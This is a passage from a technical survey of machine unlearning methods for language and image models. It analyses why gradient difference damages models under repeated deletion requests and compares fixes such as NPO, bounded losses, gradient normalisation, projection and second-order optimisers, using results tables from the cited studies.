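| Gradient ascent | 75.0 / 81.0 / 86.0 | 17.6 / 19.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 19.0 / 0 |
| Gradient difference | 78.1 / 81.9 / 86.7 | 62.5 / 70.4 / 65.7 | 16.5 / 19.0 / 0 |
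| Gradient difference, second-order optimiser | 43.7 / 80.3 / 85.3 | 22.8 / 79.0 / 81.3 | 17.4 / 82.3 / 77.0 |

In this test, the retain term delayed the collapse by one request. The repeated 19.0 almost certainly reflects broken output, because three different states of the model got exactly the same score on retained authors, with no variation between runs. Empty or repetitive answers would produce identical scores, since they would count as correct whenever they happened to be closest to the true answer.

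The third request was ten times the size of the first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coming third from the effect of being large. In the last row, which uses the same loss and the same requests, the model forgot just as much by the end but kept most of its knowledge. Applying gradient difference three times therefore doesn't always cause the collapse. The optimiser made a large difference, as it did in the single-request comparisons by Agarwal and colleagues.

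Gao and colleagues also tested requests of equal size, so request size can't explain the differences between results. A model that sorts customers' messages by purpose had to forget the categories for work, then travel, then home, with 400 examples per request. With gradient difference, accuracy on the categories to keep was 90.8% after the first request, 12.7% after the second and 75.5% after the third.

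In the paper's third stream of requests, a model had to forget school biology, physics, chemistry and economics in turn. Gradient difference again made the model produce empty or repetitive text.

MUSE has a similar test with longer documents. It divides 3.3 million tokens of BBC news into four parts and has the model forget one part at a time. Methods with a retain term also trained on 1.6 million tokens of other news, separate from the test articles. With gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, knowledge of the retained articles fell markedly as requests accumulated. The paper plots this decline but doesn't list the values. In the single-request news test, where the forget set was about as large as one of the four parts, gradient difference halved the same score, so the first request probably caused much of the decline.

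The results could depend heavily on when training on each request stops. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) points out that the original test doesn't specify this. If Lee and colleagues applied their usual rule of stopping once retained knowledge falls below the retrained model's, training on every request after the first would have stopped after one pass.

The later paper repeated the four requests with a larger retain set drawn from pretraining data, and neither of the methods it tried lost much usefulness. One was NPO with a KL term, which was among the methods whose performance fell in MUSE. The retain set is a likely reason for the difference, but a method must also forget what it is asked to forget. In MUSE's single-request results, NPO with a KL term stayed useful partly because it forgot too little. It scored 49.0 on knowledge of the forgotten articles,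 while the retrained model scored 33.1.

### Drift and overlap

Researchers often blame the damage on drift, meaning that the weights move further from their original values with every request. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) describes a method that makes the idea easy to see. To remove a book, it trains the current model further on that book, records how the weights changed, and subtracts the change from the weights it started with. Unlike gradient difference, it needs no extra retain set. When an author asks for another book to be removed, the method repeats the procedure on the model left by the last request. If $u_k$ is the change recorded for book $k$, the weights after $K$ books are

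$$\theta_K = \theta_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k$$

How far the model has moved depends on whether these changes point the same way. Suppose each has length 1. After 100 books, the model is 100 units from its starting point if all the changes point the same way, but only 10 if they are all at right angles to one another. Similar requests should therefore do more harm than unrelated ones.

This is the reasoning behind the remedy in *FIT to Forget*, which has three parts:

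- **Filtering.** The method drops passages that closely resemble text it has already unlearned. It keeps a similar passage if leaving it out would noticeably change the model's loss on the request, so that "My name is Alice" isn't skipped because "My name is Bob" came earlier.
- **Choice of objective.** It measures how sharply the loss reacts to small changes in the request's input. If the reaction is weak, it trains the model on random labels. If it is moderate, it uses NPO, and if it is strong, NPO with a KL term.
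- **Choice of layers.** It switches off each layer in turn to see how much the loss changes, then updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most.

None of the three objectives is gradient difference. Xu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B with each part removed. The cells give forgetting and retention scores, as before.

| Version | After 60 requests | After 180 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
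| Complete method | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.71 |
| Without filtering | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| Without choice of layers | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.43 / 0.51 | 0.40 / 0.48 |
| Without choice of objective | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.16 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.07 |

Filtering raised the forgetting score by 0.25 after 60 requests but by only 0.07 after 300. If overlap between requests caused the cumulative damage, this benefit should have grown with the number of requests. Overlap does seem to hurt, but these results give no sign that the harm from it grows.

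Restricting the layers helped, which supports the view that changing fewer weights does less harm. This benefit also stayed about the same from one request to the next.

The choice of objective is the only part whose benefit grew, from 0.11 after 60 requests to 0.59 after 300. Xu and colleagues conclude that adapting the objective to each request prevents collapse. A simpler possible explanation is that the fixed objective in the last row was much harsher than NPO with a KL term, which scored 0.59 and 0.60 when used on its own for all 300 requests, compared with 0.14 and 0.07 in that row. If so, a gentle fixed objective would have avoided most of the collapse without any adapting.

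Drift is also hard to reconcile with the results for gradient difference on Llama-3-8B. The weights kept changing between request 60 and request 300, yet the model got better. Distance from the original weights can't be the whole explanation, because the direction of the later changes also matters a lot.

### Retain data that no longer covers what the model knows

A retain term protects only what its examples represent. One unlearning request may weaken an unrelated ability too little to notice, but a series of requests can weaken it further each time while scores on the retained data still look good.

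The customer-message experiment shows this. Gao and colleagues drew their retain data from material similar to the forget set. They also tested the model on two unrelated tasks, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing and whether one follows from the other. Accuracy with gradient difference was as follows.

| Test | Before unlearning | After request 1 | After request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
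| Categories to keep | 99.8 | 90.8 | 75.5 |
| Same meaning | 88.0 | 39.9 | 12.9 |
| One follows from the other | 88.7 | 31.6 | 1.7 |

Each question in the unrelated tasks has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get about half right. Scores of 12.9 and 1.7 mean the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers. Between the second and third requests, the retain data restored scores on the categories it resembled, but scores on the two unrelated tasks did not recover.

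Gao and colleagues also repeated the three TOFU requests with a tenth of the retain data. The second-order version of gradient difference had remained usable through all three requests with the full set, but with the smaller one its final accuracy fell from 82.3% to 40.7% on retained authors and from 82.1% to 40.1% on general facts about the world. Accuracy on the questions to forget barely changed. A method that trains the model to decline the forget questions lost less than three points on retained authors under the same cut. Gradient difference depends heavily on its retain data because nothing else limits the gradient ascent on the forget data.

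Swapping in other data did not help much. In the school-science stream, every method tested got much worse at the retained science once 90% of the retained questions had been replaced with questions about common sense.

This explanation has the best support, since the researchers changed the retain data while keeping the requests the same. The problem is also likely to grow over time. Gao and colleagues note that a developer may lose access to the original training data as licences expire and privacy rules change, and people may ask for some of the retain examples to be deleted.

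### Earlier material that comes back

A later request could also undo an earlier one. Most tests with language models can't detect this, because they measure either the newest forget set or the average over all forget sets. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, in *Forgetting Knowledge Localization and Isolation for Continual Forgetting of Pre-trained Vision Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had classifiers forget 80 of 100 classes in four requests of 20, and after each request they tested the classes forgotten earlier. The methods could use only a small stored sample of images from the classes to be kept.

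On a set of everyday photographs, a method called DELETE reduced accuracy on the first 20 classes from 83% to 6%, but after the second request it rose back to 71%. With DER++, the replay method that Liu and colleagues had adapted for forgetting in 2022, accuracy on those classes rose from 4% to 63%. With SCRUB, it stayed at zero throughout.

Yang and colleagues did not test gradient difference, so their results show only that forgotten material can return and that whether it does depends on the method. Gradient difference could have the same problem, because each new request trains the model further on retained text, some of which may be related to what the model forgot before. Gao and colleagues saw forgotten material return this way outside a stream of requests. A model that had learned to give random answers about school science scored 59% on the forgotten subjects, and further training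 on a public set of science questions raised its score to 83%.

The rising forgetting score of Llama-3-8B in *FIT to Forget* is probably not another example. The model had collapsed, so its predictions for the forgotten records had to become more accurate again before they could resemble the retrained model's. Recovering ordinary grammar would by itself produce much of that rise.

Yang and colleagues also say that unlearning methods accumulate severe errors over several requests, and give SCRUB as an example. Their results only partly support this. On a set of faces, SCRUB's accuracy on the classes to keep was 63.1% after the first request and 66.9% after the fourth, compared with 74.6% and 72.7% for the original model. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the first request. On the everyday photographs, a variant of SCRUB declined from 75.5% to 62.3%. The test may also get easier with each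 request, because the model has fewer wrong answers to choose from, and only 20 classes are left by the end.

### One large batch or several small ones

Because repeated unlearning is dangerous, a developer might want to save up requests and process them all at once. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

Smaller requests did less damage to accuracy in the face experiments. Yang and colleagues also had the classifiers forget 5, 10, 50 or 90 classes in a single batch. With all ten methods they compared, accuracy was higher after forgetting 80 classes in four steps than after forgetting 50 at once. Here is the accuracy on the classes to keep for four of the methods.

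| Method | 50 classes at once | 90 classes at once | 80 classes in four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | 55.6 | 52.3 | 60.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 53.6 | 31.8 | 59.7 |
| DER++ | 56.8 | 52.5 | 61.8 |
| SCRUB | 58.7 | 9.0 | 66.9 |

The columns cover different classes. The last column has fewer classes left than the 50 column, which could have made its test easier. That can't explain the comparison with the 90 column, where only 10 classes were left and the test should have been easier still. A more likely explanation is that each request in the series came with its own training on the retained classes, so the model could recover before the next request.

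Some evidence from language models points the other way. Gao and colleagues split a TOFU forget set of ten authors into five requests of two authors each, and used a second-order optimiser to train the model to decline the forget questions. Accuracy on retained authors fell from 84.2% after the first request to 75.2% after the fifth. It ended at 81.5% when the same method handled the 40-question request and then the 200-question one. The five-request sequence also removed less, leaving accuracy on the forget questions at 54.2%, compared with 34.1% after the two-request sequence.

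MUSE tested unlearning with four successive requests and with single batches of increasing size, up to the same total of 3.3 million tokens. Among the single batches, the largest left the model least useful. The paper treats the two results as separate failings of current methods and does not compare the model after the fourth request with the model after the largest batch. That comparison could have settled whether gradient difference does more damage when requests arrive one after another than when they are handled together.

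A fair comparison would hold the forget data, the retain data and the total number of updates constant. None of these experiments does all three, so there is not yet good evidence that batching makes gradient difference safer. The face results are a reason to suspect that very large batches are dangerous in themselves.

### What continual learning adds

Handling a stream of deletion requests is continual learning in which the model must also forget some of what it learned, so methods for protecting old skills ought to carry over. They did surprisingly well on the everyday photographs. Yang and colleagues combined retained accuracy and forgetting into one score, averaged over the four requests. Their proposed method scored 87.0, Learning without Forgetting 86.2, elastic weight consolidation 82.5, and SCRUB, which was designed for unlearning, 74.3.

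That method consists largely of familiar parts: a small replay sample, a term that keeps the model's outputs on that sample close to its previous outputs, and the kind of capped forgetting loss that Du and colleagues used for their anomaly detector in 2019. It also identifies the layers most involved in the forgotten classes and adds a term that separates the model's internal features for forgotten and retained classes.

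Any method that holds a model close to an earlier version has to decide which version to use. Yang and colleagues use the model from just before the current request. This lets the model adjust after each deletion, but the term also preserves any damage from earlier requests. If each request shifts the outputs slightly in the same direction, the shifts add up even though each one stays within the limit. Using the original model instead would prevent this, but that model still contains all the information people have asked to have removed. A developer could limit the comparison to prompts unrelated to any request, but would then again have to choose data that covers enough.

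Another idea from continual learning is to keep the changes made for each request separate. Gao and colleagues freeze the original weights and train one small LoRA module to do all the unlearning. When a new request arrives, a penalty pushes the new changes toward right angles with the earlier ones. This should keep a later request from undoing an earlier one, and total movement grows most slowly in this case. A separate detector compares each incoming question with the forgotten material and sets how strongly the module is applied.

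The method uses no retain data. After the three TOFU requests, its accuracy was 15.5% on the questions to forget, 84.9% on retained authors and 88.8% on real authors. It did worse in Xu and colleagues' longer stream of requests, where its scores on Llama-3-8B fell from 0.93 and 0.90 after 60 requests to 0.64 and 0.63 after 300. The original weights never changed, so drift in them can't have caused the decline. Xu and colleagues argue that the detector makes more mistakes when forgotten and retained material overlap. They also object that the frozen weights still contain the forgotten knowledge and somebody might reactivate it, which is a serious objection when a request is based on privacy law.

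Continual learning also suggests a way to treat learning and unlearning as one optimisation problem. The penalty from elastic weight consolidation, $\tfrac12\sum_i F_i d_i^2$, approximates the rise in the total loss on the old data if the developer adds up $F_i$ over all the old examples instead of averaging it. To learn new data, the developer adds its loss. To forget part of the old data, the developer subtracts the loss on that part:

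$$\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\, d_i^2 \;+\; L_{\text{new}} \;-\; L_{\text{forget}}$$

This looks like gradient difference with the retain loss replaced by a penalty, but the penalty approximates the loss on all the old data, including the part to forget. Subtracting the forget loss therefore cancels that part and leaves an estimate of the loss on everything else, which is what retraining would minimise. Gradient difference subtracts the forget loss from a retain loss that never included it, so it overshoots the retraining objective.

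The cancellation works only near the weights where the developer computed $F_i$, because the penalty is a good approximation only there. Every request moves the model further from those weights. To keep $F_i$ accurate over a long series of requests, the developer would have to recompute it from old data, and so would still need to keep a representative sample of that data.

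## Which changes to the objective reduce the damage

Researchers have proposed many fixes for gradient difference, and each one also tests an explanation of the damage. If changing one part of the method while keeping the rest fixed reduces the damage, that part was probably a cause. New methods usually change several parts at once, so the most useful evidence comes from ablations, experiments that add or remove a single part.

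### Ascent that weakens as the model forgets

The subtracted loss can grow without limit, and ascent pushes harder on a token as the token becomes less likely. In 2019, Du and colleagues addressed this with a cap that switches the ascent off at a fixed loss. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the ascent gradually instead. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives the method from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. NPO drops the favoured answer and trains only on the one to avoid.

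Let $\rho$ be the probability the model now gives to a forget answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

$$\frac{2}{b}\log\bigl(1+\rho^{\,b}\bigr)$$

where $b$ is a positive setting. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the ascent gradient for that answer multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\rho^{\,b}}{1+\rho^{\,b}}$$

At the start $\rho = 1$ and $W = 1$, so the first step is ordinary gradient ascent. With $b = 0.1$, the weight is 0.67 when the answer's probability has fallen to a thousandth of its original value, 0.18 at a ten-billionth, and 0.02 at $10^{-20}$. Because $\rho$ covers the whole answer, the fall per token is much smaller. In a 50-token answer, a fall to a ten-billionth means that each token's probability is still about 63% of its original value on average. As $b$ approaches zero, the weight stays at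 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this slows the drift of the weights in logistic regression, provided there are no more forget examples than features and the examples are nearly at right angles. The distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Between steps 100 and 10,000, the distance grows a hundredfold under ascent and roughly doubles under NPO. NPO still needs a stopping rule because the distance never stops growing.

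Their TOFU experiments on Llama-2-7B compare gradient difference with NPO plus a retain loss, changing only the forget term and keeping the same retain loss, learning rate and ten epochs. When the models had to forget 5% or 10% of the authors, the forget quality of gradient difference peaked below the 0.05 threshold for passing and then collapsed. NPO with a retain loss passed on both sets and levelled off. The paper plots each method at its best epoch, which should have favoured gradient difference because its peak was brief, but it still failed. A developer without a retrained model could not identify the best epoch.

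Without the retain loss, NPO passed on the 5% set, but on the 10% set only the version with a retain loss both passed on forget quality and kept the model generally useful. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2, they were surprised that forget quality improved along with usefulness. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes well-formed wrong answers, as a retrained model would. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 lowered forget quality on the 10% set. Larger forget sets needed larger weights, and the method passed with a weight of 5 when the model had to forget 50% of the authors and with a weight of 12 when it had to forget 90%.

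The comparison by Bu and colleagues gives another reason to keep the retain loss. The NPO objective, as they state it, has no retain loss. After NPO unlearning on TOFU, Phi-1.5 scored zero on the retained questions, Falcon-1B scored 0.11 and GPT2-XL scored 0.14. After equal-weighted gradient difference, the same three models scored between 0.25 and 0.31. For these models, training on retained data protected performance on the retained questions more than weakening the ascent did.

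The benchmark results of 2025 and 2026 described earlier support NPO mainly as a way to preserve general ability. It did poorly on privacy, and it beat gradient difference on the tug-of-war score in only one of Lu and colleagues' four experiments. On LUME, Ramakrishna and colleagues found that NPO's scores on the retained documents were still falling towards zero after ten passes.

NPO still doesn't use the right stopping point for each answer, which is its probability under the retrained model. It weights an answer by how far its probability has fallen from the original model's, so an answer that retraining would barely affect starts with the same weight as one that retraining would erase. NPO adds little computation, since the developer can compute the original probabilities once and store them.

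### A bounded loss, tested by itself

Cha and colleagues bound the forget term in a different way. Let $p$ be the probability of the token to forget and $q$ the probability of the most likely alternative. Their inverted hinge loss is

$$1 + p - q$$

The inverted hinge loss always lies between 0 and 2. Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is $p\,(1 - p + q)$, which goes to zero as the target's probability $p$ does. In the earlier four-token example, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, the first step lowers the target's logit by 0.35 and raises the others by 0.30, 0.045 and 0.005. Ascent also raises the second token's logit the most, but by a smaller margin. The two methods differ more in later steps. When ascent had cut the target's probability to 0.017, it was still lowering the target's logit by 0.98 per step, whereas the inverted hinge loss would lower it by 0.03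 at the same probabilities.

Cha and colleagues replaced the forget term of gradient difference with this loss and kept the retain loss unchanged. They trained models to forget 32 passages of 200 tokens each, using Wikipedia text as the retain set. Training stopped once a model reproduced the passages less well than unseen text, or after 20 passes. The table gives perplexity on general text, where lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that chose uniformly at random among 54 tokens would have a perplexity of 54.

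| Model | Before | Gradient difference, all weights | Inverted hinge, all weights | Gradient difference, LoRA | Inverted hinge, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 17.8 | 54.2 | 18.1 | 129.4 | 32.9 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 11.5 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 31.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 10.4 | 17.9 | 10.7 | 61.1 | 22.2 |

On the smallest model, with all weights trainable, the bounded loss did almost no damage even though it needed 17.2 passes on average, compared with 4.6 for gradient difference. The number of updates therefore can't explain the harm gradient difference did there, and the form of its forget term very likely does. On the 1.3-billion-weight model, gradient difference did no harm by this measure. With LoRA, the bounded loss helped all three models, but they often forgot too slowly. After all 20 passes, the middle model still correctly predicted 45% of the tokens it was meant to forget,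 compared with 31% after gradient difference, so part of its better perplexity with the bounded loss comes from forgetting less.

The complete method, LoKU, changes how the LoRA matrices are initialized to speed up unlearning. LoRA normally starts with matrices that have no effect on the model. LoKU uses Fisher information to find the part of the original weights that matters much more for the forget set than for the retain set, and moves that part into the LoRA matrices. This requires one extra round of gradient calculations on both sets and a matrix decomposition for each layer.

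Using the same starting point with both losses gives a second test of the unbounded term. With the bounded loss, it reduced the number of passes for all three models, and perplexity improved or stayed about the same, at 24.0, 14.7 and 16.0. With gradient difference, it also reduced the number of passes, but perplexity rose from 31.8 to 54.5 on the middle model and from 61.1 to 68.7 on the largest, though it fell from 129.4 to 89.5 on the smallest. Speeding up training is therefore riskier when the forget term is unbounded.

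Unlearning with a bounded loss can still go too far. When LoKU removed 10% of TOFU from Llama-2-7B, some runs reached a forget quality close to the retrained model's and then got worse. The loss reaches zero only when the model is certain of its former second choice. Retraining would not produce that certainty, and the second choice may be a synonym for the word to forget.

### Gradients of unequal size

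Even a well-behaved forget term can overwhelm the retain term if its gradient is much longer. Bu and colleagues therefore divide each gradient by its own length before subtracting. Their method, normalised gradient difference, updates the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{r}{|r|} - \frac{f}{|f|}\right)$$

where $r$ and $f$ are again the gradients of the retain and forget losses.

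Suppose a model has two weights, with retain gradient $r = (0.2,\ 0)$ and forget gradient $f = (0.6,\ 1.908)$. Their lengths (0.2 and 2) and the cosine between them (0.3) match the earlier worked example. Gradient difference uses $r - f = (-0.4,\ -1.908)$, which raises the retain loss by $0.08\,\eta$ and the forget loss by $3.88\,\eta$. Dividing each gradient by its length gives $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0.3,\ 0.954)$, whose difference is $(0.7,\ -0.954)$. The first weight now moves in the opposite direction, so the retain loss falls by $0.2 \times 0.7\,\eta = 0.14\,\eta$. The forget loss still rises, by $(1.820 - 0.42)\,\eta = 1.40\,\eta$.

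This works for any two gradients that don't point in exactly the same direction. For a small step, the retain loss falls by $\eta\,|r|(1-c)$ and the forget loss rises by $\eta\,|f|(1-c)$, where $c$ is the cosine between the gradients. The guarantee applies to plain gradient steps, but Bu and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales the combined gradient.

Normalising also stops the retain gradient from shrinking as the model fits the retain data. This shrinkage usefully makes the steps smaller, but a normalised gradient always has length 1, so the learning rate has to shrink the steps instead. Every ten updates, the scheduler mentioned earlier tries two small steps on the retain data, one in each direction, fits a parabola to the resulting losses and sets the learning rate to the value at its lowest point. Bu and colleagues tested the scheduler and the normalisation separately on Phi-1.5. Each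 table cell gives recall of the forgotten text, then the score on retained questions.

| Method | Fixed, hand-tuned learning rate | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, equal weights | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| Each loss divided by its own value | 0.43 / 0.75 | 0.23 / 0.73 |
| Normalised gradient difference | 0.02 / 0.61 | 0.01 / 0.75 |

Normalisation alone doubled the retained score at about the same level of forgetting, which is good evidence that the difference in size between the forget and retain gradients causes much of the damage. The scheduler alone made gradient difference worse, and it helps only when the step direction lowers the retain loss. Normalising the losses instead of the gradients caused much less forgetting, so the size of a loss does not reliably indicate the size of its gradient.

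With both parts enabled, four of the five models in Bu and colleagues' TOFU experiments kept at least 72% of their score on retained questions while recall of the forgotten text fell below 0.05. Falcon-1B kept only 43%, no better than with gradient difference at a retain weight of 0.9. On MUSE's news task, Llama-2-7B's retained-knowledge score fell from 0.646 to 0.556, compared with 0.275 after equal-weighted gradient difference. The model also kept 60% of its knowledge of the articles it was meant to forget, while gradient difference left 38%. The retrained model in MUSE's own results kept about half, so 60% may be nearer the right amount.

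Bu and colleagues do not compare any of these results with a retrained model, and they count any recall below 0.1 as success, so they would not notice overshooting. The update also has no mechanism to stop the forgetting. The method adds little computation, a few forward passes every ten steps, but the developer has to keep the two gradients separate until their lengths have been computed. Lu and colleagues' 2026 comparison includes neither this method nor LoKU, so most of the evidence for both comes from the papers that proposed them.

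*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* handles unequal gradient sizes more simply, by taking a smaller forget step. In the two-weight example, shrinking the forget gradient to less than a third of its length makes the retain loss fall, and shrinking it to a tenth gives the same direction as normalisation. But this scaling, like any fixed coefficient, can fail later in training. The paper also blends the weights with fresh random values at every step to make the forgotten data harder to relearn. The random share must be very small, because even keeping 99% of the current weights at each step would leave only 37% of the original values after 100 steps.

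### Gradients that point in conflicting directions

Projection removes the part of the forget gradient that would harm the retain data. The usual version replaces $f$ with

$$\bar f = f - \frac{r\cdot f}{r\cdot r}\,r$$

and takes an ascent step along $\bar f$. For the same two gradients, $r \cdot f = 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ and $r \cdot r = 0.04$, so the fraction is 3. Subtracting $3r = (0.6,\ 0)$ from $f$ leaves $\bar f = (0,\ 1.908)$. This is at right angles to $r$, so a small step along it doesn't change the retain loss. The forget loss rises by $1.908^2\,\eta = 3.64\,\eta$, nearly as much as with gradient difference.

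A version called PCGrad adds ordinary descent on the retain data to this step. The image-generation paper *UNO* proposes the reverse, removing from $r$ its component along $f$ and taking a descent step along what is left. These updates all combine the same two gradients, so at any step each matches gradient difference with some retain weight $\beta$. The next table gives that weight for the worked pair, with the changes in loss per unit of learning rate.

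| Method | Update | Matching $\beta$ | Retain loss | Forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | $r - f$ | 0.50 | +0.08 | +3.88 |
| Projected ascent | $3r - f$ | 0.75 | 0 | +3.64 |
| PCGrad | $4r - f$ | 0.80 | −0.04 | +3.52 |
| Normalised | $5r - 0.5f$ | 0.91 | −0.14 | +1.40 |
| Projected descent | $r - 0.03f$ | 0.97 | −0.04 | 0 |

Normalisation and projection are therefore both ways of recalculating the retain weight at every step. This helps explain why Bu and colleagues found no single fixed weight that worked well across models. Since both methods adjust this weight, they solve overlapping problems, and their benefits may not be additive.

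The projection in the last row does not raise the forget loss, to first order. The model instead forgets the material as it trains on other data, as in ordinary catastrophic forgetting. On *UNO*'s digit generator this was slow, but image quality ended at 23.0, close to the original 20.7, whereas alternating ascent and descent had ruined it. On faces, the same projection got down to only about 4% male faces in the time allowed, missing the target of at most 2%.

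*UNO*'s main method tries to remove the conflict itself. It trains on the retain data with an added penalty on the squared cosine between the gradients:

$$L_r(\theta) + \lambda \cos^2(r, f)$$

The penalty is smallest when the gradients are at right angles. On the digits, this method removed the 1s about 18 times faster than projected descent and reached an image quality score of 21.8. The penalty requires second derivatives, so each step took three times as long on the digit generator and almost ten times as long on the face generator.

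Traces of the forgotten data remained in one of the two models. After a single run of the relearning attack described earlier, the forgotten digit came back about 0.3 times as strongly as in a generator trained only on the retain set. Male faces came back 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly, so the face generator had stopped producing them without losing the information it had learned about them.

Patel and Qiu, in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, reduce the conflict without an explicit penalty. They take a trial step on the retain data and compute the forget loss at the weights that result. Applied to gradient difference, this would give

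$$L_r(\theta) - L_f(\theta - \alpha r) \;\approx\; L_r(\theta) - L_f(\theta) + \alpha\, r\cdot f$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the trial step. Minimising the last term steers training towards weights where the two gradients conflict less. Patel and Qiu measured the average gap from a retrained image classifier over four scores, including accuracy and a membership attack. They compared their method with Scissor Hands, which projects gradients explicitly, and SalUn, which adds a forget loss to a retain loss and updates only selected weights.

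| Forget set | Trial step | Scissor Hands | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.89 | 1.62 | 2.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 2.62 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 3.96 | 4.11 | 10.45 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 8.07 | 15.08 | 8.54 |

Both methods that deal with conflict beat the plain sum when the forget set was small. When half the data had to be forgotten, the plain sum beat Scissor Hands on both datasets and the trial-step method on one. The three methods also differ in other ways, so these results only moderately support the idea that conflict causes the harm.

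Projecting away one average gradient has an obvious weakness. A step can leave the average retain loss unchanged while raising it for some examples and lowering it for others. Hoang, Rana and colleagues, in *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, protect a whole space of directions instead. For each layer of an image classifier, they find the main directions in the inputs that the retained images produce, collect them as the columns of a matrix $M$, and change the layer's gradient $G$ to

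$$G - G\,M M^{\top}$$

The layer then gives nearly the same outputs for retained images after the update. The developer saves a summary of these directions after the original training and subtracts the forget set's contribution when a request arrives, so unlearning needs no retained images. After the classifier forgot 500 images from one CIFAR-10 class, its error on them was 9.9%, against 9.3% for the retrained model, and unlearning took 88 seconds, compared with 1,021 for retraining. Hoang and colleagues also used a different forget loss and used validation data to stop early, so these results don't isolate the effect of the projection.

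All these direct tests of conflict used image models. In a language model, retained text may occupy so many directions that it leaves little room for the update. If the retain set contains paraphrases of the forget set, $f$ may lie almost entirely along $r$, and projection would remove nearly the whole forget gradient. The model would fail to forget, but that is easier to fix than the collapse that gradient difference caused in that situation. Projection also protects the retain loss only to first order, and it does not limit the forget loss or protect knowledge outside the retain set.

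### Taking curvature into account

A step that is safe to first order can still do damage if the loss curves sharply. SOUL, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the gradient-difference loss and replaces the optimiser with Sophia, a second-order optimiser originally designed for training language models from scratch. Write $m_i$ for a running average of the gradient for weight $i$ and $h_i$ for a running estimate of the curvature in that weight. The update is

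$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_i}{\max(\gamma h_i,\ \epsilon)},\ 1\right)$$

where $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ are small positive settings and the clip keeps the fraction between −1 and 1. Suppose two weights have the same average gradient of 0.01, while $\gamma h_i$ is 1 for the first and 0.02 for the second. The fractions are 0.01 and 0.5, so the second weight moves 50 times as far. The optimiser makes most of its changes where the loss is flat and the first-order estimate is reliable. The clip limits how far any weight can move in one step, however large the forget gradient becomes.

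In the comparisons described earlier, Agarwal et al. and Gao et al. changed the optimiser but kept the loss, and both found large improvements. These are among the strongest ablations for any repair to gradient difference, but they don't show why changing the optimiser helps. Switching optimisers changes both the curvature scaling and the way large steps are limited, and the best learning rate may change too.

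Using curvature doesn't guarantee a good result. Lu and colleagues' 2026 comparison didn't test SOUL, but it did test another second-order method, SCuReNewton. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, SCuReNewton had a tug-of-war score of 0.25, compared with 0.61 for gradient difference under an ordinary optimiser, and took 540 seconds instead of 55. On the other three tasks it scored about the same or worse. Sophia needs much less memory and computation, since it stores two numbers per weight, as Adam does, and in its original design estimates the curvature only every ten steps. But it still minimises the same unbounded loss, and Agarwal and colleagues' membership scores suggest that it can overshoot further than the ordinary optimiser.

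### Telling the model what to aim for

None of these changes gives the model a target at which to stop. Georgiev and colleagues' experiment showed how much a target helps by using a retrained model's outputs as one, but developers don't have those outputs.

The simplest substitute is to train the model to answer "I don't know". This loss reaches its minimum when the model gives that reply, so it doesn't diverge. But the refusals reveal whose data was unlearned, and they can spread to other questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also answered "I don't know" to commonsense questions.

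DareU, the method of Lu and colleagues, leaves the wording open and sets a target for where the answer seems to come from. Their name for this is data de-attribution. Let $A(i, y)$ be a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that the data of owner $i$ influenced the answer $y$. The aim is to minimise

$$\sum_{i}\ \text{average of } A(i, y) \text{ over answers to questions about owner } i$$

where the sum runs over the owners whose data the model should forget. Ideally the score is zero after retraining for every forget question, whereas the retrained model's loss varies widely from question to question. The method works as follows:

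1. Train a small language model to recognise whose data a text came from, and use its probability for each owner as the score.
2. Have the main model answer the forget questions, and score each answer at regular intervals as it grows.
3. Use reinforcement learning to make low-scoring answers more likely, with a limit on how much each update can change the model.
4. Alternate these updates with training that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's, using a KL divergence.

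The Sullivan question from TOFU shows how this objective differs from gradient ascent. The original model's correct answer scored 0.9998, the retrained model's answer, an invented book, scored 0.006, and "keen keen keen" scored 0.28. Lower scores are better, so the objective rewards a plausible invention more than gibberish, and gibberish more than the correct answer.

DareU's lead in the tug-of-war score may not come from the target alone, because the method also limits its updates and replaces the ordinary retain loss with a KL divergence. The attribution score is also limited by the accuracy of the classifier, which identified the right source 88% of the time on TOFU.

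The method needs more time and data than gradient difference. Removing 400 scientific abstracts from Llama-2-7B took 1,595 seconds, compared with 109 for gradient difference and 7,853 for retraining. The classifier also has to train on the whole dataset, with every text labelled by owner. This is feasible for a company that has fine-tuned a model on its clients' documents, but hard when the model was trained on the web.

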